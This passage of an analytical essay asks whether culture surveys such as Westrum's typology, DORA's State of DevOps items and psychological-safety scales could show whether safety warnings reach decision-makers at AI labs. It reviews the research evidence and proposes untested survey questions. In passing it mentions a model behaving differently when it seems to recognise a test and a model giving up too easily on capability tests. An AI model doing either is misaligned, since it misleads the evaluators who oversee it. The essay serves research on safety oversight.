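Very little of the evidence linking culture scores to patient safety tests Westrum's typology. The questionnaires named in Vikan's 34 studies include SOPS, the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire and several less common ones, but none is based on his typology. A hospital with a good SOPS score may well be generative in Westrum's sense, but the studies didn't measure this.

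Speroff, Nwosu and colleagues (2010), in *Organisational culture*, surveyed 1,406 staff at 40 hospitals belonging to one American company and sorted the hospitals by type of culture. Fifteen had a mainly hierarchical culture, another 15 had a mainly "group" culture built on teamwork, and the other ten were balanced. Group culture correlated positively with most parts of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (0.44 to 0.55), while hierarchical culture correlated negatively.

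Speroff and colleagues' culture types come from the Competing Values Framework, not from Westrum. Their hierarchical culture sounds much like his bureaucratic type, but their group culture is about teamwork, whereas his generative type is about putting the mission first. They also compared one set of survey answers with another, so their study provides no evidence about harm to patients.

Mannion's case studies of English hospital trusts only partly fit Westrum's typology. At the low-performing trusts, loyalty to the leadership group came first and questioning senior managers' decisions was the greatest taboo, which is close to Westrum's pathological type. The high-performing trusts, however, had a tradition of top-down command, with explicit targets and strict monitoring. They had started to give local managers more freedom, but they clearly did not have the level playing field that Westrum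 describes.

The best remaining hospital evidence for Westrum comes from the studies of Edmondson's eight departments and the heart surgery teams. Both are about how people handle information, which is close to what an AI lab would want to know, but neither used a Westrum questionnaire or showed that fewer patients came to harm. Anyone who cites hospital research to support using a Westrum score at an AI lab is therefore relying on evidence from different instruments as well as a different industry.

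## Do software teams with better Westrum scores perform better?

Unlike the hospital researchers, DORA has used the Westrum items themselves. In several years of its surveys, with different respondents, people who describe their culture as generative also tend to report better results. But the same people rate both the culture and the results, and most of the results are about how fast software ships or how well the business is doing.

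### The results by year

The early State of DevOps reports linked Westrum scores to software delivery performance and to overall organisational performance. Delivery performance covered how long a code change took to reach users, how often teams released changes and how quickly they recovered from failures. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) lists these measures among the reports' survey-based metrics, so the figures were respondents' estimates.

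DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* again found higher organisational performance in generative cultures. As in 2021, people in those cultures reported less burnout. They also reported more stable teams, better documentation and more reliable services.

The 2022 report's most specific figure on culture is that high-trust, low-blame organisations were 1.6 times as likely as low-trust, high-blame ones to have above-average adoption of certain security practices. The low-trust group combines Westrum's pathological and bureaucratic types. The practices come from SLSA, a framework meant to stop attackers from tampering with software while a company builds it. Respondents rated 13 practices, such as having two people approve every change, from "not established at all" to "completely established".

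If 35% of the low-trust organisations had above-average adoption, a ratio of 1.6 would mean that 56% of the high-trust ones did. DORA gives a burnout result in the same report as a ratio of odds. If the 1.6 were also a ratio of odds, the high-trust figure would be only 46%.

The survey also asked about a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a footnote, respondents in generative cultures were no more likely than others to agree with the NIST statements, although DORA credits trusting cultures with better adoption of both frameworks in its list of main findings. DORA suspects that people tended to agree with the NIST statements whatever their situation, which could have hidden a real difference.

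The NIST statements are closer to what an AI lab would want to know, because they cover whether the organisation deals with threats effectively, tests security early and monitors public reports of vulnerabilities. The 1.6 comes from the SLSA practices, which are mostly about how a company builds its code and have less to do with warnings.

In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023*, teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance. The report scores organisational performance from 0 to 10, based on survey answers about customers, profits and market share, so the figure does not mean 30% more profit. The average score was 6.3. If the 30% compares average scores, generative teams might have scored 7.15 and the others 5.5.

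The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same two scores would be 5.29 and 4.3, and the difference would shrink to 23%. Culture did not stand out among the things DORA measured, since a focus on users went with 40% higher organisational performance and flexible computing infrastructure with 30%.

Few respondents in 2023 described a very bad culture. The average Westrum score was 7.3 out of 10, and three-quarters of respondents scored above about 6, which is on the favourable side of neutral. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about what happens in an organisation that punishes people for reporting bad news.

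DORA's questionnaire for its 2025 report contained none of the six statements, so that survey could neither confirm nor revise the 30%.

DORA's often-quoted totals of 33,000 and 36,000 respondents are cumulative. The 33,000 took part over eight years, and just over 1,350 of them (about 4%) answered in 2022. Based on the difference between the totals, 2023 probably had roughly 3,000 respondents. In 2022 DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and an online panel, and asked them to pass the survey on. This is a reasonable way to reach software engineers, but it is hard to tell which organisations their answers represent.

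### What "predicts" means

DORA often writes that culture "predicts" or "drives" an outcome. These words come from structural equation modelling. Researchers first combine the answers to several questions, such as the six culture items, into a score for each construct. They then specify the effects they expect, such as an effect of culture on performance, and estimate the strength of each one.

With only two constructs, and both scores expressed in standard deviations from the average, the model is

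performance = b × culture + error

If b is 0.4, we would expect an organisation one standard deviation above average on culture to be 0.4 standard deviations above average on performance. Culture predicts performance here only in the sense that knowing an organisation's culture score improves a guess about its performance score. DORA's respondents rated both in the same questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that culture scores forecast later performance.

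In this simple case, b is the correlation between the two scores, which is the same whichever way the arrow points. If the researchers had drawn the arrow from performance to culture, they would also have got 0.4, and the model would have fitted the data equally well.

A longer chain of constructs can have the same problem. Suppose culture improves security practices with a strength of 0.5, and security practices improve performance with a strength of 0.4. The model then implies a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, between culture and performance. Reversing both arrows gives the same correlation, so the direction comes from the researchers' theory.

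In its 2022 methods section, DORA calls the study cross-sectional, meaning that everything was measured at about the same time, and describes its modelling as correlation-based. Yet elsewhere in the report, DORA describes a chain from technical practices through security practices to performance as "a causal chain that is being detected in the data". It then reasonably asks whether its measure of security practices might reflect how well a team performs in general.

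Performance could affect culture, rather than the other way around. A company that has just signed its biggest customer can be relaxed about a failed release, while one about to lay people off may start looking for someone to blame. Money could also improve both culture and performance, by paying for better tools and enough staff that nobody has to work weekends.

Chance is another possible explanation. DORA explores more than 100 statistical paths for each report, so a few could look significant by luck, as in the Chinese hospital study with 84 comparisons. DORA tries to guard against this by retesting effects in later years.

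Those repeats sometimes overturn a finding. Trunk-based development, in which programmers merge small changes into a shared version of the code, was associated with better delivery in every earlier report since 2014, but with worse delivery in 2022. DORA suggests this may be partly because the sample was less experienced, since the share of respondents with more than 16 years' experience had fallen from 41% to 13%. Small changes to the model may also have contributed.

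The link between culture and organisational performance also held after the same change of sample, which is a good reason to think it isn't due to chance. However, a bias that affects the survey every year could produce the same result.

### One mood, two ratings

The most obvious bias of this kind comes from same-source data, in which the same people report both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose culture has nothing to do with performance, and four companies cover every combination of middling (4) and good (6) culture and performance. Two employees of each company fill in the survey, a gloomy one who marks everything one point too low and a cheerful one who marks everything one point too high.

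| Real culture | Real performance | Gloomy employee's ratings (culture, performance) | Cheerful employee's ratings (culture, performance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

The real values have a correlation of zero, but the eight pairs of ratings have a correlation of 0.5, even though nobody lied. A survey of 36,000 people who answered in this way would also produce a correlation of 0.5. If different people had rated performance, and their moods were unrelated to those of the people rating culture, the correlation would average out to zero.

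Mood accounts for half of the variation in these invented ratings, which is probably more than in real surveys. But answers can also be linked in other ways. For example, an engineer who knows that profits are up may conclude that the company is well run and rate its culture more highly.

Some outcomes are less vulnerable to this bias than others. Questions about release frequency have answers such as "between once per week and once per month", and a cheerful engineer is unlikely to report monthly releases as daily. The early reports' link between culture and delivery therefore seems less vulnerable than the 30% for organisational performance, which depends on respondents' views of how the business is doing.

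The footnote about the NIST statements is also some evidence that mood can't explain everything. Respondents rated those statements on the same agreement scale as the Westrum items, so a cheerful person should have given high ratings to both. Yet generative cultures had an advantage only on the SLSA practices, which used a different scale. This argument is weaker if DORA is right that nearly everyone leaned towards agreeing with the NIST statements.

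### Psychological safety in software teams

Research on psychological safety has the same problem. *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, found through a search in June 2024 and by following up references. Fifteen of the studies used Edmondson's scale. Four found a positive link between psychological safety and team performance.

None of the 28 studies drew on several sources, such as one group of people to rate psychological safety and another to rate the results. The review also found no studies that followed teams over time. In *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams*, one of the four studies on performance, Lenberg and Feldt acknowledged that relying on the same respondents for both ratings may have inflated their correlations.

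Nine studies used interviews, which avoid this bias. Some of the research suggests that psychological safety improves software quality because people discuss problems and admit mistakes. This is plausible, but interviewees can misjudge why their project went well.

Several findings in the review relate more closely to warnings than team performance does. Safdar and colleagues (2017) found that developers with high psychological safety tended to ask their teammates for knowledge, while those with low psychological safety preferred sources outside the team. Santana and colleagues also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, covering many industries, in which information sharing and learning behaviour had the strongest links with psychological safety of the outcomes examined.

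Software developers also have many occasions to raise awkward points. In a 2024 study, Santana and colleagues identified seven interpersonal challenges for developers, including disagreeing with suggestions and pointing out errors. These can arise in code review, when one programmer checks another's work, and the comments often remain visible for years. The engineer who found the frozen machines faced a similar challenge, because a friend had written the scoring program.

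A larger and more recent review does little to strengthen the case. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) covered 112 studies from 2006 to June 2026, four times as many as Santana and colleagues, partly because it also included research on "human factors" in general. It still found few studies that followed teams over time or could establish causes, and little evidence about which methods of raising psychological safety work.

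Manzoor and colleagues also found that researchers had paid much less attention to decision-making than to communication and collaboration. This gap is unfortunate for AI labs, because a team can talk openly about a dangerous test result and still have no effect on the decision to release the model.

They caution that the number of studies on a theme doesn't show how strong an effect is. They also give the number of studies on barriers to psychological safety as 63 in one place and 89 in another, so their counts should be used with care.

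### Checks from outside DORA

Ideally, an independent replication would use the six Westrum items but measure team performance from a source other than the respondents. Two studies by researchers outside DORA each do part of this.

*A Study of Adoption and Effects of DevOps Practices* (Offerman, Blinde and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 123 people about 14 practices and used DORA's measure of delivery performance. Small, frequent releases correlated with the delivery measures at 0.18 to 0.51. Automated deployment correlated with aspects of organisational performance at 0.25 to 0.48. Reviewing code one change at a time had five negative correlations with organisational performance, though none was statistically significant.

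Most of these results fit DORA's general claim that modern practices and good performance go together. But Offerman and colleagues did not test Westrum's typology, and they note that they measured only respondents' perceptions of performance. With 123 respondents, a correlation must also be at least about 0.18 to be significant, so the weakest result for frequent releases is barely significant.

Trinkenreich and colleagues used the Westrum items in their study at Globant, but they compared culture with things like work satisfaction and burnout, and the same employees answered all the questions. Their study is much better evidence that the six items belong together than that generative teams deliver better software.

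Records from software systems could provide a stronger test. Companies already log when they release code and when a service fails, and these logs don't depend on anyone's mood. According to *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges*, Nicole Forsgren and Mik Kersten recommend measuring DevOps with both surveys and system data. Surveys can cover culture and burnout, which the logs don't record, and can reveal problems with how a company collects its system data.

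A company with 60 software teams could give them the six Westrum items in January and compare the scores with each team's failures from February to July. It should also adjust for failures in the previous six months, because teams that had recently had many failures might rate their culture lower. This would remove the same-source problem and make it less likely that earlier performance explained the scores. It would still not establish that culture caused any difference in failures, since the higher-scoring teams might have software that is easier to maintain.

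### Frequent failures and rare disasters

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure outcomes that are poorly suited to an AI lab. DORA counts a shorter time from finished code to release as better performance. If the engineer's warning about the frozen machines led to a two-day rerun before launch, the lab would score slightly worse on delivery than if it had ignored her.

Stability is a more relevant outcome, because a culture that hides problems should lead to more failed releases. In DORA's 2022 data, between 46% and 60% of changes caused failures at the lowest-performing teams, compared with at most 15% at the best. But these were mostly problems such as outages, and the best teams usually restored service within a day. A lab that withdraws a model can't undo the harm if someone has already used it to break into a hospital's computers.

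Software teams also have far more failures to learn from than AI labs do. DORA assumes four releases a day, or 1,460 a year, when it estimates how often the best teams deploy. If 5% of those fail, a team has 73 failures a year, and a gap between its culture score and its record should soon become obvious. Suppose an AI lab releases four major models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing severe harm. It would expect to cause severe harm about once every 12 years. The lab could have a high culture score and a poor system for passing on warnings for a decade before the outcomes revealed the problem.

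In 2022, DORA did ask about rare events, having respondents estimate the likelihood of a security breach or a complete outage in the next 12 months. People at high-performing organisations were less likely to expect a major error, which DORA describes as "a more positive outlook". They may well have been right, but people will also be optimistic if nobody has told them about the problems. An OpenAI employee who had not heard about the two emails to executives could have given a reassuring answer in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

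## Would a high score show that warnings reach the people who decide?

Even if everyone at an AI lab answered DORA's six statements sincerely and the average were 6.5 out of 7, the score would not show that warnings reach the people who can stop a release. For that, the statements would have to cover everything that must go right for a warning to reach those people, a property that psychologists call content validity. The statements cover openness within a team fairly well but leave out most of what happens above it.

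### Why the questions might transfer

The case for borrowing these questions is that the same things block bad news in nearly every kind of organization. Westrum blames differences in rank, unhelpful bosses, internal conflict and departments that don't share information, and he draws his examples from air forces, hospitals, broadcasting and nuclear power.

Research on ordinary offices supports him. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

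Twelve people feared being given a label such as "troublemaker", and eleven feared damaging relationships they relied on. Ten thought speaking up would be futile, nine feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion, and eight didn't want to upset or harm somebody else. Many gave more than one reason. The engineer who found the frozen machines would recognise the worry about upsetting or harming somebody else, because a friend wrote the scoring program. The order also fits one AI lab insider's comment to AIWI about expecting subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

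The 40 participants were part-time MBA students who volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so people with experiences to report may be overrepresented. This makes the 85% figure a poor estimate for any other workplace. But the reasons don't depend on what a company makes, so they very likely apply to AI researchers too. A lab can reasonably borrow questions about fear and blame, but it is doubtful that those questions are enough.

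### Open teams and blocked routes

The engineer's own team was open, but her warning was still lost higher up. If three managers in a row each kept the main point of a message 80% of the time, only about half of messages would reach the top with their point intact. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how modest losses at each level add up.

Psychologists have long known that people dislike delivering bad news, which they call the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Employees seemed to filter information most when they wanted promotion and distrusted their supervisor, though the evidence was inconsistent. The same could happen at a fast-growing AI lab, where a middle manager may well want promotion.

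Westrum gives an example from the US Army. Professors at the Army War College found that required training often took more hours than units had. Commanders couldn't change the requirements, so they chose which training to do and lied about the rest, and the top commanders didn't know. Soldiers in such a unit might discuss the problem freely among themselves, and a survey about their team would record that openness but not the fact that their commanders had lied about the training.

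*Who says there's a problem?* (MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of whether a team score predicts warnings. In the study, 214 employees responded to four scenarios about introducing new software. In each, they divided 100 points between sending their own leader a message about a threat and one about an opportunity. They gave threats 40 points on average.

Scores on Edmondson's psychological safety scale did not predict how many points an employee gave to threats; the correlation was −0.01. Higher-ranking employees gave threats more points, with a difference of about five between the bottom and middle thirds of the company and again between the middle and top thirds. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, employees who felt closer to their leader gave threats fewer points.

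This is a reason not to treat a psychological safety score as a measure of upward warnings, but it doesn't show that psychological safety is useless. Employees had to choose between two messages, whereas the engineer had to choose between sending a message and staying silent. People in a psychologically safe team might send more of both kinds of message. The researchers also told employees that they would have a better chance of winning a $100 prize if their leader took an interest in their messages, which rewarded them for guessing what the leader wanted to hear. More than half of those who explained their choices stressed a positive tone, while 5% stressed passing on concerns.

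The subject of the message mattered more than rank. Threats scored about 22 points lower in one scenario than in another. Some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed could likewise discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. An engineer may readily report a scoring bug but hesitate to say that the lab rushes all its tests. A general statement about messengers doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of message.

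It also matters whom people speak to. For *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013), Detert, Burris and colleagues surveyed staff at 93 small branches of nine North American credit unions. Each employee marked, on a list of named colleagues and managers, the people they took ideas for improvement to. About a year later, senior executives rated the branches, so the two measures came from different people.

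Executives rated a branch about 0.2 points higher for each additional employee who took ideas to its manager, on a scale where ratings typically varied by about one point. Ideas from staff at other branches were also associated with better ratings. But executives rated a branch lower when a larger share of its coworker pairs exchanged ideas. Coworkers may have been talking to each other instead of to someone who could act, or employees at struggling branches may have had more to complain about.

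Detert and colleagues also asked the usual question of how often employees make suggestions to their direct supervisor, and the branch average of the answers did not predict performance. The study measured ideas for attracting business and pleasing customers rather than warnings, and a branch with at most 15 staff has little hierarchy. Still, it suggests that an AI lab would learn more by asking who hears a concern than by asking how freely people talk.

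The person who needs to hear a warning is often well above the employee's manager. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in four units that had scored differently on survey questions about speaking up. They found that leaders at many levels influenced whether employees thought they could speak up. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, interviewees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. Edmondson's scale and the five DORA statements that begin "On my team" don't cover these leaders. Rofcanin and colleagues reviewed research on such leaders in *Leadership in layers* and found it scattered, with inconsistent definitions, so there is no well-tested set of questions about them to borrow.

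### Heard, but not answered

The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring could honestly have answered yes if a survey had asked them in June 2026 whether staff can take safety concerns to senior leaders. A lab where all staff had the same experience would score very well on that question even though, if the two are right, it had added no safeguards.

A survey therefore needs to measure separately whether staff can reach a leader and whether they get a response that deals with the concern. Ten of Milliken's 40 interviewees gave futility as a reason for staying silent. One, who worked in the entertainment industry, said the problem was less about being able to communicate than about "their inability to hear me". Someone like this might report no fear, like the NHS staff who feel secure raising a concern but doubt that anyone will deal with it.

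MacMillan and colleagues also showed leaders messages that appeared to come from their own employees but were written by the researchers, and asked how much interest the leaders had in each. Among the highest-ranking employees, threats raised by people the leader was not close to attracted more interest. Leaders may assume that a senior person they barely know wouldn't raise a problem without good reason. This interaction between rank and closeness comes from data on 44 leaders and contradicts the researchers' prediction, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, the employees whose threats interest leaders most are not the ones most comfortable dealing with those leaders.

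Asking leaders whether they listen won't show whether warnings reach them. As Westrum points out in his talk, managers who don't want bad news probably won't get it, and then won't know what they are missing. An executive who has received no warnings this year can sincerely report that the lab deals with every warning it gets.

### Things nobody thinks to mention

Fear can't explain every silence. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups everybody read the complete descriptions. In others the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only part of it, as in this version:

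| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| What each student read | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

Each student knew a different two of A's good points, so the group knew all eight. The students only had to tell one another what they knew, and the researchers had told them that others might have different information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the best choice until the group combines its information.

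When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with only 18% when the information was divided among members. In the version shown in the table, discussion increased support for B from 61% of students to 75%. Seven groups with divided information did choose A, but each included at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

Even with no boss in the room and no career at stake, the students mostly talked about what they all knew and what supported their existing preferences. In a similar experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose between two professors for a teaching award. They again talked more about information that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

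A release meeting at an AI lab could go the same way. Everyone has seen the summary with the 6% success rate. One person also knows that 70 runs froze, another that the model did better with a longer time limit, and a third that an outside tester found a simpler way in. Each person assumes their fact is a minor detail because it doesn't seem alarming alone. All of them could still sincerely agree that their team actively seeks information and welcomes bad news.

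Stasser and Titus studied students making one-off choices about imaginary people, and designed the descriptions to mislead them. Real meetings have agendas, written reports and people whose job is to raise objections. Groups may also overlook less if they believe their question has a demonstrably right answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea with a murder mystery. But the meeting has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, which mostly has no right answer, unlike whether its success rate is above 8%.

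Westrum applied the hidden-profile research to organisations, which he thinks favour the well-known, the normal and the good news. When the head of a nuclear power plant asked him how to be sure of hearing faint signals, he had no answer. He later settled on the three conditions in his 2016 talk, which are his considered opinion rather than the result of a study. Each of them would need its own question at an AI lab:

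- Staff must feel **aligned with management**. An engineer who believes that executives care only about the launch date has little reason to spend an evening on an odd log file. None of DORA's six statements covers this.
- They must have **expert knowledge**, or be able to get it, to judge whether something is wrong. A nurse usually knows what a normal dose looks like, but there may be no equivalent for a model that behaves slightly differently when it seems to recognise a test. The six statements don't cover this either.
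- They must feel **empowered to speak up**. The messenger statement covers part of this, since people who expect punishment won't feel empowered. Someone can be free from punishment and still feel that it isn't their place to speak.

Westrum also thinks managers need "requisite imagination", the ability to picture how things might go wrong and then probe for it. He thinks they usually don't ask, so it would be useful to add a question about whether leaders ask for unwelcome details to the usual ones about whether staff volunteer them.

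### What counts as a warning?

Hospital staff broadly agree that a wrong drug or an infected wound is a failure. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit on the risk it would accept. Labs have thresholds for particular abilities, such as the 8% in the invented example, but these cover only the dangers someone thought of beforehand. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing to look for others.

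The engineer knows that 9% is a problem because her lab has set a limit of 8%. A colleague who notices the model flattering distressed users, or giving up too easily on a test of its own abilities, has no such limit to go by. One team might call either behavior a safety warning, another a quality problem, and a third an interesting research result. Harm from an AI model may also happen far from the lab and months later, so staff get less feedback on their judgments than nurses do.

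A team's score depends directly on what it counts as a warning. Suppose two teams each find ten worrying results in a year. One regards all ten as warnings and passes on eight. The other regards only two as warnings and passes on both. When both teams are asked whether they always report safety concerns, the second will sincerely give the better answer, even though it reported a quarter as many results.

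Henriqson and colleagues, in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, note that people who talk about a "good safety culture" often assume agreement on values, beliefs and behaviour about risk. AI labs have less of that agreement than most places. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger sees a serious chance of human extinction within a decade, but the engineers who maintain test servers there probably don't all share his view.

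The questions about cooperation are harder to interpret at an AI lab, which has good reasons to keep some groups apart. It may want to limit how many people see the results of a biological weapons test or have access to an unreleased model. But DORA's fourth statement is that the team encourages collaboration across functions, and Westrum counts discouraging links between groups as a sign of a pathological culture. OpenAI staff complained for years that access was too loose. If the company tightened access, its Westrum score might fall even as its security improved.

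A warning can cross an information barrier between teams only if someone on the other side is allowed to hear it. A researcher who can't discuss a weapons test with the release team needs to know who can. Campos and colleagues propose an audit function insulated from peer pressure, and a lab could give the auditors access to every team. Even with full access, a security specialist might not see why a chemist is worried. *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research* discusses how groups bring different expertise, language and ways of working to poorly defined safety problems.

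### Can a survey ask about power?

Some critics would consider this approach naive. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, argue that safety research has either neglected power or treated it as something managers can hand down by inviting people to speak. They point out that hospitals teach junior surgeons to question senior ones, yet the juniors still need letters of recommendation from those seniors. An AI lab could likewise run a course on speaking up while a director still decides who works on the next model.

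They object to culture surveys in particular because combining individual attitudes into one property of an organisation can silence conflict. They also criticise "ladders" of cultural progress (for which they cite a 1993 paper by Westrum) because organisations may do whatever it takes to look better on them.

More fundamentally, they argue that it matters who gets to say what happened. After two Boeing 737 accidents, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault turned out to be in the rudder's control units, which needed a very expensive fix. When the machines froze, the manager had the power to call 70 missing results "infrastructure problems". Nobody had to silence the engineer, because the manager's description was the one that was passed on.

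The reply is that researchers can use surveys to ask about power and show its effects. Tear and Reader (2018), in *Safety culture and power*, analysed answers from 13,573 staff at 21 national air traffic organisations. Managers viewed safety culture more favourably than frontline staff did, and the gap separating managers from controllers and from administrative staff was wider in countries where people accept large differences in power. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless contributed to silence. Dekker and Nyce themselves cite hospitals where doctors rated the culture as fairer than nurses did.

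An AI lab can publish survey results by rank and treat a large gap between executives and engineers as a finding, which seems a good answer to the complaint about averages. It doesn't answer the complaint about who defines the problem. If executives choose the questions, they will probably ask whether engineers are brave enough to speak up and ask little about who rewrote the engineers' summaries. Having engineers help draft the questions would partly fix this.

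### Six questions to try

The questions below are untested examples. Most ask about particular events, because a general statement about openness can obscure where a warning stopped.

| | Question | Possible answers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the past 12 months, did you see anything that made you think a model, a test or a safeguard might be unsafe, even if you weren't sure? | Yes; no | Weak signals |
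| 2 | Thinking of the most serious case, whom did you tell? | Nobody; a teammate; my manager; someone higher; someone able to stop or delay the work; I wasn't allowed to tell the person who needed to know | The route, and secrecy |
| 3 | Did your main point reach someone able to change the decision while there was still time? | Yes; no; I don't know | Arrival above the team |
| 4 | Did anyone with that authority tell you what would happen and why? | Yes, with a reason; yes, without a reason; no | Response |
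| 5 | At the last release review you attended, did anyone ask what each person knew that the others might not? | Yes; no; I haven't attended one | Hidden profiles |
| 6 | A scoring program has counted 70 frozen test runs as failures. Would you report this as a safety concern, and to whom? | Open answer | Agreement on what counts as a warning |

The sixth question has no score. If half of a testing team would report the frozen runs to a release committee and the other half would file a software bug, the lab needs to know about that disagreement. A real survey would need several such cases, including some with no threshold to refer to. The list leaves out alignment with management because a direct question about it would be hard to distinguish from asking whether people like their leaders.

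As with DORA's items, averaging the answers would hide the problem. Suppose 400 people reply and 80 saw something worrying. Of those, 68 told somebody, 30 believe their point reached a person with authority in time, and 12 heard a reason. With these separate counts, the lab could focus on the 38 people who spoke up but don't believe their point arrived in time.

To start testing, a dozen engineers could read the questions aloud and explain what they think "unsafe" or "able to change the decision" means. The lab would then need to check that the questions work the same way for executives and engineers, and ideally at other labs too. As a precedent, *Safety sans Frontières*, by Reader, Noort and colleagues, examined how well the measurements in a safety culture model developed for the air traffic industry worked in 17 European countries.

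People answer the third question according to what they believe happened, a weakness that better wording can't remove. The engineer believed her manager had passed on her point about the threshold, so she would probably have ticked "yes".

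## What would distort the answers at an AI lab?

The engineer would have ticked "yes" in good faith, but other people will deliberately slant their answers or skip the survey. At an AI lab, most of the likely reasons would lead people to do so in ways that make the culture look better than it is.

Take an invented lab with 200 staff in ten teams of 20. On DORA's scale from 1 to 7, nine of the teams (180 people) average 6, while the safety testing team averages 2. The company's mean is

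(180 × 6 + 20 × 2) / 200 = 5.6

Everyone in this example answered honestly, but the average of 5.6 still hides the low score of the team whose warnings matter most. A board would probably be pleased with that average.

### Fear of being identified

A tester who reports that her team punishes people for bringing bad news has to trust that nobody will work out who she is. A manager who can see results by team, job and years of service may be able to identify her. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, Version 2.0 User’s Guide* (2019) warns that some hospital staff worry so much about this that they may cross out the code identifying their hospital. Fear should push scores up, because frightened people either answer favourably or don't answer.

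The usual remedy is a minimum group size. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2019) told its staff that the yearly survey of federal employees reports only on units with 10 or more responses, even when someone breaks down a unit's results by demographic group. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that ran its own survey of federal staff in late 2025, withheld results for agencies with fewer than 30 responses, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

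A minimum group size doesn't protect a small group if readers can calculate its hidden result from the published ones. ATHN (2023), a network of clinics for blood disorders, gives the example of a table of 1,000 patients by type of insurance, in which the smallest count is hidden. The other five counts add up to 997, so the hidden one is 3. Averages can reveal hidden results in the same way. If the invented lab hides the testing team's score but publishes averages of 5.6 for all 200 people at the company and 6 for the 180 outside the team, anyone can calculate that the team's score is (200 × 5.6 − 180 × 6) / 20 = 2.

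Oregon Public Health Division's *Guidelines for Reporting Small Numbers to Protect Confidentiality* (2015) recommends hiding further figures in tables that include totals, so that readers can't work out the hidden ones by subtraction. The board then sees less, and a four-person team testing for weapons risk may be the one it most needs to hear about. An outside firm could hold the raw answers and describe such a team's concerns to the board in general terms, though staff would have to trust the firm.

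Who holds the answers may matter as much as what gets published. In June 2026 the US government told its agencies to run their own staff surveys instead of relying on a central one. Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) warned that leaders would probably find it easier to see individual answers, and that staff might skip the survey or answer favourably for fear of retaliation. The organisation opposed the change, but its prediction is sensible and also applies to a lab that runs its own survey.

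The evidence that full anonymity makes answers more candid is mixed. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, randomly assigned 324 male veterans to three levels of privacy and asked them about matters such as sexual abuse. They expected more privacy to increase disclosure, but the share reporting sexual abuse, which ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, was highest at the intermediate level. Response rates did not differ significantly.

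Murdoch and colleagues suspect that privacy changes who replies as well as how honest they are. Each group had fewer than 70 respondents, and the veterans weren't answering questions about an employer, so the trial doesn't show that anonymity is useless at an AI lab. It does mean that a lab can't assume a lower score is more accurate just because the survey was anonymous. Anonymous answers are also hard to link to other records.

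### Shares and secrets

Many AI lab employees own shares in their employer, or hope to. A bad score in the press could in theory cost them money, which gives them a reason to rate their employer generously. But at a lab with 5,000 respondents, changing one answer from 1 to 7 raises the average by only about 0.001. So a shared feeling that outsiders are hostile, or a hint from a manager, seems more likely to inflate the scores than employees' financial interest.

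Confidentiality terms could have a similar effect. OpenAI's old agreements with departing staff concerned disparagement, but current staff may also not know whether telling a survey firm about a test of an unreleased model breaks their contract. Those who are unsure will probably leave the comment box empty or skip the survey.

No survey reviewed here has measured either effect at an AI lab, so we can only guess at their size. A lab could reduce the first by keeping company-level scores out of the press, roughly as AIWI does by promising not to rank employers, but then the public and rival labs' staff would not see how each lab scored. For the second, the lab's lawyers could state in writing that answering is not a breach. This would take little effort, but the lawyers might want to cover only tick-box questions, which would leave out the comments where people explain what happened.

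### The people who don't answer

AHRQ tells hospitals to expect replies from about 30% to 50% of the people they survey. *Associations of psychological safety and perceptions of organizational environment among healthcare workers* got 685 replies from 1,700 staff at one hospital, or 40%, despite several reminders.

Suppose 40% of a lab's staff reply to a survey, and 80% of them say that executives listen. The true figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 32%, if everyone who didn't reply disagrees, to 92%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is likely, but the range would be just as wide at a larger lab with the same response rate.

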